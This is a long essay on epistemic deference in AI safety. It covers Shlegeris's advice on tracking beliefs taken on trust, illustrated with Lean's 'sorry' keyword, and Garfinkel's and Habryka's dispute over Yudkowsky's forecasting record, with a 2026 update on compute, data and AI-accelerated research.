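# Deference to leading figures in AI safety: Shlegeris's and Garfinkel's essays

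## What deference means and Shlegeris's advice on it

Deference is believing something, or acting on it, because a trusted person believes it rather than because one has checked the reasons. Everyone defers about most things. For example, few patients could explain why their prescribed dose is right. Newcomers to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, defer early and heavily because the main arguments are long and draw on several disciplines.

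People usually contrast deference with having an inside view, a phrase with two meanings. Forecasting researchers use it to mean judging a case by its details instead of by base rates, which are how often similar things have happened before. In AI safety and in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, an inside view is a person's own model of why a claim is true, and that model can include base rates.

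Another distinction is between a person's independent impression and her all-things-considered view. Her independent impression is the credence, or probability, that she would give a claim on the arguments alone. Her all-things-considered view is her credence after she has also taken other people's opinions into account. The EA Forum wiki entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that it had no agreed term. Confusing the two misleads others in a group. If Ann adopts Bob's opinion and reports it as her own, Carl counts two independent opinions when only Bob has thought about the claim. This is called an information cascade or, when it results from deference, as here, a deference cascade.

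Buck Shlegeris wrote about deference in 2020, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and has since led Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who has led a research institute called the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom deserves no special weight.

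### Proofs, sketches and "sorry"

Buck Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020) explains the thinking behind a workshop he had planned for committed effective altruists. He doubted that the essay was insightful or well argued enough for its scope, but posted it because that seemed better than not posting it. He was pretty confident that its habits of thought were healthy for him, thought it fairly likely that they would help others, and was less sure of his ideas for the movement as a whole. That ranking looks right, because he supports his advice on private thinking with reasons that a reader can test, but bases his advice on culture largely on his impressions of the people he had met.

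Shlegeris distinguishes a proof, which must cover every detail, from a proof sketch, which only suggests why something might be true. The argument that first won him over to AI safety was a sketch: superintelligence would be a big deal, and nobody knows how to pick a good goal for one, so trying to work that out might be valuable. He later found three hidden assumptions in it. The first was that AI would not progress gradually from matching the power of a few dozen people to matching that of all humanity. The second was that no other upheaval, such as whole brain emulation, nanotechnology or a technologically enabled tyranny, would arrive first. The third was that people could do useful technical work before they knew what kind of technology would produce the dangerous systems.

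Shlegeris believes that all three objections have pretty good answers, but he doesn't give them, so a reader who accepts this is deferring to him. He doesn't regret having been credulous, because ten years later he still accepted the conclusion. He thinks his mistake was failing to notice that he had only a sketch. He also relied on others when deciding which problems mattered most. The web notes *Epistemic deference* quote him as saying that he "just made friends with people whose cause prioritization I trust" and let them convince him.

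To keep track of such gaps he borrows a device from Lean, a proof assistant: a program in which a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language and the computer checks each step. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, which instructs the program to treat a statement as proved and carry on. Someone who wants to prove C might begin by writing `sorry` for the entire proof. She then breaks the job into pieces:

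```
theorem goal (A B C : Prop) : C := by
  have hA  : A := sorry
  have hAB : A → B := sorry
  have hBC : B → C := sorry
  exact hBC (hAB hA)
```

The last line derives C from three pieces: A holds, A implies B, and B implies C. Lean can check this step before any of the three has been proved. If the step fails, she has avoided proving three statements that would not have given her the theorem. If it works, she replaces each `sorry` with a real proof, or with a smaller structure that has its own `sorry`s, until none remain. The last stretch can be laborious. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes a participant in a Lean workshop whose group spent five days, eight hours a day, proving open goals before he put in the final step.

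Lean can also list every axiom a finished theorem depends on, and the list shows any leftover `sorry`. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. They released the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no `sorry`. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements and proves none of them outright. Anyone who studies the guide can be sure of the theorem, because a machine has checked it, and can still point to thirteen places where the explanation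 is incomplete. Shlegeris recommends holding beliefs about the world in the same way, though people have to list the assumptions behind a belief themselves because a computer can't do it for them.

### A worked example

A newcomer in 2020 who believes that AI safety research is worth doing could write down her premises, including the three assumptions that Shlegeris found, and note why she accepts each one. For one of them, her real reason might be "Nick Bostrom says so", which is Shlegeris's own example of a marked gap. Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. The credences below are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

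| Premise | Why she accepts it | Credence | What would change her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will build AI far more capable than themselves within decades | Understood: she can make the case herself | 0.9 | A long stall in AI progress |
| Giving such a system a safe goal is hard | Understood: she can show how obvious goals go wrong | 0.8 | A method that reliably instils the intended goal |
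| AI will go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for people to correct mistakes (a fast takeoff) | "Nick Bostrom says so" | 0.5 | Bostrom recanting, or a flaw in his reasons |
| No other upheaval comes first | She had never thought about it before writing the list | 0.8 | Signs that a rival technology is closer |
| Research done now will apply to the systems that people eventually build | Partly understood, from work on existing systems | 0.7 | A new kind of AI that makes present methods useless |

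Multiplying the column gives about 0.20. Suppose she would give a fast takeoff a probability of only 0.2 on the arguments alone, and Bostrom's opinion raises that to 0.5. Her independent impression of the whole argument is then about 0.08. Her all-things-considered view is two and a half times as high, entirely because of Bostrom's opinion on one step. She can keep the higher figure, but if Bostrom changed his mind, or turned out to have taken the view from somebody else without checking it, she should lower it towards 0.08. Learning that he was wrong about an unrelated subject would matter much less, and only as evidence about his general judgement.

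She might also discover that a slow takeoff is just as dangerous. In that case she can remove the premise, and the product of the other four is about 0.40. Multiplying the probabilities is only right if every premise is necessary, and premises about the real world seldom are. Shlegeris saw this problem and added that, outside mathematics, he prefers weighing many separate arguments to making one complete calculation. He often changes his mind about a single argument, while his larger beliefs shift slowly. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was puzzled by the contrast, since weighing many arguments is also a calculation. He thought that most people in the field have, or should have, a few clear cruxes, which are claims that would change their minds about being in the field if they proved false. The two positions are compatible if people use the list of premises to see where their reasoning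 could fail and don't put much weight on the final number.

Shlegeris names four harms that come from not knowing which steps of an argument one has taken on trust. A person reasons worse with an argument she only seems to understand, just as a student who wrongly thinks she understands economics cannot apply it. She may repeat the argument in a conversation where it is irrelevant. She may hear a counterargument that ought to change her mind and not realise that it should. And when others find out that she cannot explain what she has been asserting, she looks like "an arrogant and careless fool", which also reflects badly on effective altruism. Shlegeris says he has been particularly guilty of this last one. Missing the counterargument is the most serious harm, because she may keep a belief after the reasons for it have failed. In the example, the newcomer would not see that a good paper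 against fast takeoff mattered unless she knew that her conclusion depended on fast takeoff.

### How to listen, and how a community should treat doubt

One way to listen to a talk is to learn the speaker's beliefs well enough to predict their answer to a new question, such as how useful it is to have effective altruists working in government. The other is to scrap the talk for parts, judging individual claims on their merits. Shlegeris thinks people should do some of both, since nobody has time to reconstruct every speaker's whole outlook. Anyone who wants to defer to a speaker has to learn the speaker's beliefs, because deferring to a view one has misunderstood is worthless. Scrapping talks for parts is how people develop independent impressions. Shlegeris advises people questioning someone prestigious to find out how that person's beliefs connect, rather than collect their conclusions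 or pick a fight.

He also favours conversations that look for cruxes, the points on which a disagreement depends, over attempts to win the argument. If the other person turns out to know more, he notes, someone who takes this approach still learns something instead of just annoying an expert.

The second half of the essay applies these ideas to effective altruists as a group, who Shlegeris suspected had become more deferential since 2015. He describes two bad cultures. In one, people are embarrassed to admit that they don't follow the argument for a piece of conventional wisdom. Flaws in the consensus then go unnoticed, and the newcomers who care most about careful reasoning leave when they see that members can't explain their own beliefs. In the other, anyone who believes something on trust is seen as a chump, and work that doesn't require a complete theory of what matters has low status.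 Shlegeris thinks an operations manager should be able to do the job without feeling inferior for lacking a model of AI risk.

In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Shlegeris described another drawback of contempt for trust. The cleverest sixteen-year-old in a class can end up with a lot of dumb opinions because she wins arguments so easily. Thinking for oneself works badly without opponents good enough to expose one's errors.

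He instead wants a place where people can say "I don't get this step" without seeming to reject the conclusion, and can change their minds on a sub-question without immediately having to say what that means for the main one. Romeo Stevens, replying to the essay, proposed using Lean's `sorry` keyword socially. A debater could declare that some of her beliefs are "cached sorries", then go away and think without conceding in public. Stevens argued that well-regarded people have much to lose and little to gain in open debate, so more of them might take part if they had an easy way to step back. The proposal is sensible, but a person could obviously abuse it by declaring a `sorry` wherever she was losing, whereas a Lean proof doesn't count until someone fills in the steps marked `sorry`.

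### The dispute over end-to-end stories

Shlegeris asks more of researchers than of operations managers. He wants researchers to have an end-to-end story, a chain of reasoning from their daily work to a good outcome in the world. He once asked an AI safety researcher how a project, if it went as well as possible, would make it easier to align powerful AI systems with the aims their makers intend. The researcher had not really thought about it, which Shlegeris believes makes the work less useful.

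Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who commented under Shlegeris's essay, replied that much academic research, including much of mathematics, consists of playing with poorly understood ideas to see what is going on. Perhaps, he suggested, AI safety also advances best through projects most of which look unpromising from end to end. Max Daniel, drawing on his own experience of doing mathematics, argued that someone whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis would do very badly by working only on things with a traceable path to a proof. His historical example was squaring the circle, the ancient problem of using a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle. Settling it took some two thousand years and modern number theory. Daniel suggested that if everyone had insisted on an end-to-end story, people might have gone on drawing circles and never developed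 the number theory.

Shlegeris answered that researchers should have arguments for their work that persuade *them*, even if the story would not convince anybody else. In a later comment he reduced this to having an approach "which they think might be useful". He also said that picking an unusually important problem is much more tractable than picking an unusually effective way to attack it. As evidence he cited Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, two alignment researchers who choose their directions very carefully, and his impression that people without a clear picture rarely do work that excites him. The impression is anecdotal, as he admitted for part of it, and it may be circular, since a person who values end-to-end stories will tend to be excited by work that comes with one.

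His historical counterexample was Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles noticed that someone had recently proved a result that might be turned into a proof of the theorem, and then worked on it for seven years. Daniel accepted the example but thought it unusual. In his view, the plan would have failed if Wiles had adopted it as an undergraduate, or if he had lived fifty years earlier, before other mathematicians had laid the foundations he needed. In Daniel's rough picture, mathematicians attack problems directly, spend a long time building tools when those attacks stall, and then attack directly again. He also volunteered an example for the other side, the Weil conjectures of 1949, which mathematicians proved within a few decades through a fairly direct effort that also produced a good deal of new theory.

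After Shlegeris weakened his demand, he and Daniel disagreed about little. Daniel tested the remaining disagreement with an imaginary researcher who studies transparency, which means making the inner workings of AI models intelligible. If she can say only that she saw the word on a list of research topics, he and Shlegeris would both be pessimistic about her career. If she can't yet show how transparency will help, but sees many scenarios in which it would and plainly understands the debate about AI risk, Daniel might well be optimistic. He was unsure whether Shlegeris would agree. Shlegeris should agree by his weaker standard, because she has an approach that she thinks might be useful.

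The comparison with Lean explains why squaring the circle remains a hard case. A story with a `sorry` in the middle is still end-to-end, so a researcher can satisfy Shlegeris while leaving most of the work undone. But researchers can only write `sorry` for a step they can state. The Greek geometers could not have written "assume this fact about algebraic numbers", because nobody had the concept. When a field lacks the concepts to state its missing steps, asking for an outline of the proof will favour ideas that people can already express. Daniel thought that the youth of alignment research might still support Shlegeris's advice, because researchers have no tested rules of thumb and a story about the goal may be their only guide. Kaufman likewise allowed that the first people to meet a problem can reasonably attack it directly, and that the Riemann hypothesis was a bad target for this only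 because so many had already failed to prove it.

Later work on that example partly supports each side. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who described months of repeated, expert-guided work by Alpöge with Claude. That was a direct attempt at the problem. Yet the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Kakaes quotes, says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and mathematicians presumably developed much of that for other purposes. The pattern is close to Daniel's alternation. It is weak evidence about how people should plan their research, though, because a collaborator like Claude changes how much work a direct attempt takes. Shlegeris had said that he would love to see a high-quality investigation of historical examples, but the commenters just recalled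 a handful of cases from mathematics.

### Whose opinion to borrow

A newcomer who has marked every step they are taking on trust still has to decide whom to trust, and the essay gives little guidance on that. Shlegeris wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been around. Ngo replied that this fails on any question where the movement is systematically wrong. If AI risk were no big deal, he argued, longer-standing members would have worse opinions about it and wouldn't notice, because they share the error. Shlegeris said that he had meant it on average, and asked whether the correlation was important. Ngo answered that the essay treats "EA experts" and "people with good opinions" as the same group and so leaves out deference to anyone else. David Manheim, another commenter, added that the correlation matters for a statistical reason, because when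 a group's errors are correlated, an outsider who is slightly less accurate on average can be more useful than one more insider.

*Epistemic deference* lists some ways to choose whom to defer to: check a random part of a person's argument closely, look at how the person performs in fields one knows, see whom other clever people trust, or examine the person's record of bets and predictions. A newcomer can examine the record without being able to follow the arguments, and Garfinkel applied this test to Yudkowsky.

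## Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky's past predictions

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. By then he publicly held that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Two months later, Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that people estimating this risk shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about it.

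Garfinkel's thesis is narrow. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him. He thought misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk (a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future). He put that risk this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, an estimate he said changed a lot and was still extremely high. But a newcomer who replaced Garfinkel's figure with Yudkowsky's would go from expecting humanity to survive to expecting everyone to die.

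Garfinkel feared that overestimating the chance of doom would lead people to neglect other dangers, including others from AI. It could also make them anxious and alienated, and make their community look irrational, cultish or even threatening, which would drive away people it needed. Garfinkel later added that one of them might do something dramatic and harmful. These are reasons to check the estimate, but they aren't evidence that it is too high. He thought deference was part of the problem because "Death with Dignity" greatly affected readers but contained no substantial argument.

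Garfinkel supported his thesis with six examples, which he called cherry-picked, and said there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed nearly all of the examples.

### Nanotechnology and the first AI project

The oldest example is an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly, and guessed that it would come "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, with extinction as the default result, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. The institute at first set out to build a superintelligent AI.

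Habryka compared citing Yudkowsky's early work to digging up someone's old school essay on communism. At school, Habryka had believed that the American economy would collapse because the government was building a surveillance state. He pointed out that Yudkowsky has disowned his early work many times and tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

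Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice, and that twenty isn't all that young. He argued that people often pick up the opinions in their school essays from others, whereas Yudkowsky had reached an unusual conclusion after a lot of thought, founded an organisation because of it and devoted his working life to it. He added that the belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one, that a different emerging technology will almost certainly kill everyone soon. Garfinkel's argument is the stronger one. A failed forecast from 1999 can't prove much about Yudkowsky in his forties, but it is more relevant than an opinion on an unrelated subject.

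The second example dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky's institute forecast that its "final-stage AI" would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute was also developing a programming language called Flare, and claimed in its documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. Garfinkel took both as signs that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights into AI, though he admitted that he hadn't evaluated Flare or properly read the technical papers.

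Garfinkel left out the sentence that follows the forecast, and Habryka quoted it. It describes the dates as "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Habryka thought the range sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one, and that expecting human-level AI by 2020 was not crazy in 2000. A fifteen-year range that its author calls a guess is weak evidence of overconfidence about dates. Yudkowsky's confidence in his method is stronger evidence of overconfidence. According to Garfinkel, as late as 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that his newest theory might let the institute build its AI with a few brilliant people. He wrote that after the period he has disowned, so Habryka's defence doesn't cover it.

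### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Borrowing a phrase, Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement". A small programming team combines some deep insights of its own with published research and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI improves its own code, which makes it better at finding the next improvement, and so on. As Garfinkel understood it, AI would have had very little effect on the world before this point, and the new system would take over shortly afterwards.

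In this scenario, insight is the only scarce resource. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power (compute) and of what Hanson called "content", which Garfinkel equates with data. If progress needs a lot of both, a team in a basement will struggle to outpace everyone else. Garfinkel argued that AI progress since the debate had fitted Hanson's view better, because huge amounts of compute and data had been central to it. Yudkowsky's emphasis on writing code reflected the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming. Hanson hadn't foreseen modern machine learning either. He praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

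Garfinkel found four main reasons for the basement scenario in the debate, and thought them very weak support for so extreme a claim:

- A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look all that complicated beside a computer operating system.
- Humans vastly outperform chimpanzees, whose brains have mostly the same architecture, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference.
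- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

Garfinkel examined the genome argument most closely. Even if the genome's length shows that about ten million lines of code are enough for a system with human abilities, computing power could still be the main bottleneck, because a short program may need an enormous amount of computation. The same reply applies to the argument from natural selection, a simple process that had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years to work with. The chimpanzee comparison is harder to dismiss, but a human brain is also about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better design from that of more computing power.

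In his main text, Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that, once an AI had developed nanotechnology, the economy would grow by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>, in not much more than a week. Output would have to double about every two and a half hours. In the exchange Garfinkel gives in a footnote, Hanson had raised the number, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for the tail end, after the AI gets nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected the AI to take "some number of years" to reach a critical point, then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, and by more after that.

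Garfinkel accepted that the figure was neither a considered estimate nor Yudkowsky's median, but argued that ten orders of magnitude with some delay would still be a very extreme prediction. It would be, but he should have put the qualification in the main text. Predicting an explosion after years of build-up is different from predicting a sudden one, and the prediction is much harder to test before the explosion happens.

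Habryka thought Yudkowsky's position was approximately correct, including the claims that progress would be localised and need relatively little compute. He still expected highly discontinuous progress, and objected that Garfinkel had made gradual progress sound like the consensus among alignment researchers. He also cited Paul Christiano as thinking that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Habryka amended his comment after Christiano replied that Hanson's forecast of when AI would arrive looked bad, but that the world looked more like Hanson's predictions than Yudkowsky's on continuity and locality.

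Habryka then estimated that Yudkowsky expected AI to take weeks to months to go from human level to superhuman, while Christiano expected a few years and Hanson decades. Christiano thought his view was closer to Hanson's than this estimate implied. He cited a 1998 essay in which, as he read it, Hanson took seriously both an economy that doubles in eight years, then four, then two, and a jump to doubling every month. He added that neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had been concrete enough in their 2008 debate for anyone to be sure.

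### How strong the classic arguments were

Yudkowsky has recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel's fourth example is that the arguments available then couldn't support such a high figure, although Yudkowsky wrote as if they were close to decisive. Garfinkel put the most stress on the weakness of the arguments for a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI. People presenting the risk often began by arguing for a fast takeoff, inferred that the first such system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and built the rest of their case on that. Many people in the field had since stopped finding the arguments for a fast takeoff compelling.

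Habryka couldn't remember any writing that described fast takeoff as necessary to the argument, and he doubted that it mattered much whether AI took one week or four years to far surpass humans. Habryka put the chance of doom above 50%, so he thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident.

Garfinkel cited two texts in reply. The first is a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky listed three claims that together make AI a critical problem: intelligence can serve any compact goal, an AI may harm people merely because it can use the resources they depend on, and AIs may gain capability very rapidly or achieve very large differences in capability. The second, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, spends two chapters on fast takeoff and the advantage it might give before it discusses an AI's goals. The book is the better evidence because Yudkowsky's third claim leaves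 open how rapid the gain must be, as Garfinkel admitted, and a large lead built up slowly would also satisfy it.

Habryka then agreed that a takeoff lasting between one week and ten years is a core premise, and that the situation would look very different if AI spent more than five years in the human range. Both men thus thought the classic arguments made an assumption about takeoff speed, but they disagreed about what counts as fast. Garfinkel later said that he would reword this part. His main claim was that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters hadn't yet addressed many of the possible arguments for a slow one. He wasn't claiming that there was a consensus against fast takeoff. This version of the criticism could be right even if takeoff turns out to be fast.

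The fifth example concerns coherence arguments. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. This means that outcomes can be given numerical scores such that the person always picks the gamble with the highest average score, weighted by probability. People who break the axioms can lose money for nothing. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she had at the start. Yudkowsky made such an argument central to a 2016 introduction to AI risk, as a reason to expect that a capable AI will consistently pursue some goal.

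Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that the theorem implies almost nothing about how an AI will behave. Even a robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that rewards twitching. Garfinkel found the objection strong and concluded that Yudkowsky had overestimated the argument. Habryka agreed that the theorem isn't enough by itself, but didn't think Yudkowsky had ever said it was. He thought the core of the argument was about competition and economic efficiency, and found it very strong. After reading comments by Shah and Habryka, Garfinkel said he would add caveats to the example or leave it out. Leaving it out seems right, because the example counts against Yudkowsky only on a disputed reading of what he meant.

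### Whether Yudkowsky has learned from his mistakes

Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these errors into account. Garfinkel knew that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work, but thought that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explained why he was slow to worry about misaligned AI, not why he had been wrong about nanotechnology. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had openly admitted the two clear errors and couldn't be expected to confess to the others, since he still believed those arguments. That is fair, so the last example has to rely on the first two.

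Garfinkel wanted Yudkowsky to write that he had spent years on a mistaken fear of nanotechnology, and to explain what he had learned and how he applied it to AI. The closest thing anyone offered was a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a character based on Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, brings up the predictions of a "certain teenaged futurist". Yudkowsky's character would rather not use the case, because he dislikes people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better, but he concedes that it is fair to mention. He says the futurist wrote in 1999 that AI would most realistically achieve transcendence in 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015.

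The character's excuse is that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such forecasts. He adds that the young man was at least "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", instead of hiding behind a very wide range. One defender correctly read this as a straightforward admission of error, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel, because Yudkowsky doesn't ask whether having been so wrong about one technology should make him less sure about another. The excuse is also a little generous, since Hanson wrote in 1990 about betting on scientific theories, as another commenter noted.

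### The record in late 2026

The nanotechnology forecast is now sixteen years overdue. The 2001 forecast also failed, though its dates seem less far off than they did when Garfinkel wrote. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would be about seven years after the end of Yudkowsky's range. He was much further off about who would build it and how, since the leading systems come from large companies that train models on huge amounts of data.

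The evidence on compute mostly favours Hanson. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is less than outsiders had assumed, but a single processor performing 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would need about 30,000 years to complete 10<sup>26</sup>. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives Yudkowsky some support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

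If that rate continued for ten years, the same processor could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model in about five hours, and a brain in a basement would be possible. But it would arrive long after the large companies had built theirs. It might not arrive even then, because many algorithmic improvements help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a technique improves efficiency 1.1 times in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Although he thinks this only slightly weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software, it is a more serious problem for the idea of a brain in a basement.

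Hanson's emphasis on content also looks good. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. They trained each model with at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations and used fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for the largest systems. Some of the gain from data came from cleverer ways of selecting it, which is a kind of insight.

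The best recent evidence for Yudkowsky is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully verify these findings.

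Cotra estimates that if only algorithms speed up, a doubling would require them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because capabilities also depend on training compute. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour alone would have to rise fourfold to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

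Either way, part of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described exists. So far it has doubled the pace of one large company over about a year, which is very different from an explosion in a basement. Progress can still change speed abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models, after the first stage of training, predict text from the company's own code. Their error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. That favours Yudkowsky on discontinuity, but not on locality, since more than one company is at the frontier. His main prediction, about what happens after an AI passes the critical point, remains untested.

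Yudkowsky rarely makes forecasts that others can check quickly, and has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". One exception is his bet with Christiano on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky gave this result about twice the probability Christiano did, it should double the odds a reader gives to his view of AI progress over Christiano's. That is a modest gain from one question, and if Yudkowsky's probability was near 16%, he also thought the result unlikely.

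## How much a mixed record should lower someone's weight

### What a selected list can show

Anyone who publishes predictions for twenty-five years will make some bad ones, and a critic who looks for them will find them. Garfinkel's six examples are therefore poor evidence of how often Yudkowsky is wrong. They count against him only to the extent that a similar list would be hard to compile about somebody else. Habryka said he could write a more compelling post against any other central figure in effective altruism, but he didn't write one, so readers can't compare the two.

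After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had found the examples. A few years earlier he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the field's intellectual history. He came away thinking that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had proved wrong. Meanwhile he kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record. After "Death with Dignity" appeared, he picked the first examples that came to mind.

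Garfinkel had planned to present his examples as the main predictions behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career. That claim would have largely answered Habryka, because a person has only a few such predictions and a critic can't pick the worst from hundreds. But Garfinkel realised that he couldn't defend it, because the category was vague, his sample could easily be biased, and he thought there was a good chance he would find successes if he reflected more. He didn't want to spend time on a full accounting, so he dropped the claim and called the examples cherry-picked. The list is still a fair answer to people who call the record exceptional without mentioning the failures, but it can't show that the record is worse than average.

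Garfinkel also conceded that his main thesis was "importantly under-supported". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives two reasons for deferring to Yudkowsky: he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else, and he developed many of the early arguments. Garfinkel believed that the bad predictions at least cancelled out these advantages, but he hardly argued for this. He said he should have either defended that judgement or presented the essay only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

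When he restated the thesis, he also compared Yudkowsky with established alignment researchers and the staff who study such questions at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, instead of with anyone smart who had thought about AI risk at length. This version is much easier to defend, since it allows that Yudkowsky deserves more weight than most people who have thought about the subject.

A LessWrong user called Jotto had already made a different complaint in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objecting that Yudkowsky had several times implied that he had a great forecasting record when he had no record of the right kind. Jotto wanted forecasts published in advance, with probabilities, that were clear enough for everyone to agree whether the event happened and numerous enough to rule out a fluke. Yudkowsky had meanwhile called the forecasters on Metaculus, a site that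 collects and scores such predictions, "excruciatingly predictable".

Jotto reserved the term "track record" for scored forecasts. By that standard, Garfinkel's examples aren't a track record either, since few of them came with a probability and a critic selected them afterwards. One commenter was annoyed that Jotto had still shared Garfinkel's essay on Twitter. Jotto replied that Yudkowsky tells people he anticipates events well while deliberately preventing anyone from scoring his forecasts. That is a reasonable complaint about boasting, but it doesn't settle how much to trust someone without a scored record, and most people a newcomer might listen to instead probably lack one too.

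### Originality and reliability

Ngo agreed with Garfinkel that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, and that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident. He still downvoted the essay and called its thesis "transparently false". He believed that hardly anyone alive had thought better about this very hard subject than Yudkowsky, and that people with cleaner records mostly had them because they had never made big claims. He considered a mixed record unavoidable for anyone who made such claims in a new field.

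Ngo thought that deference on big questions about the future was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine. He thought exact credences mattered less, and that judging people by their stated credences would reward the wrong ones. People who say little make few mistakes, and someone who reports an all-things-considered view, already averaged with colleagues' views, will look more sober than the colleague who had the idea and reports an independent impression. Newcomers who defer to the person who looks more sober are then relying on a view that already includes deference to others.

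Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his credences deserve unusual weight. He argued that the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. Similarly, the physicist who first developed the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of that theory if he were still alive.

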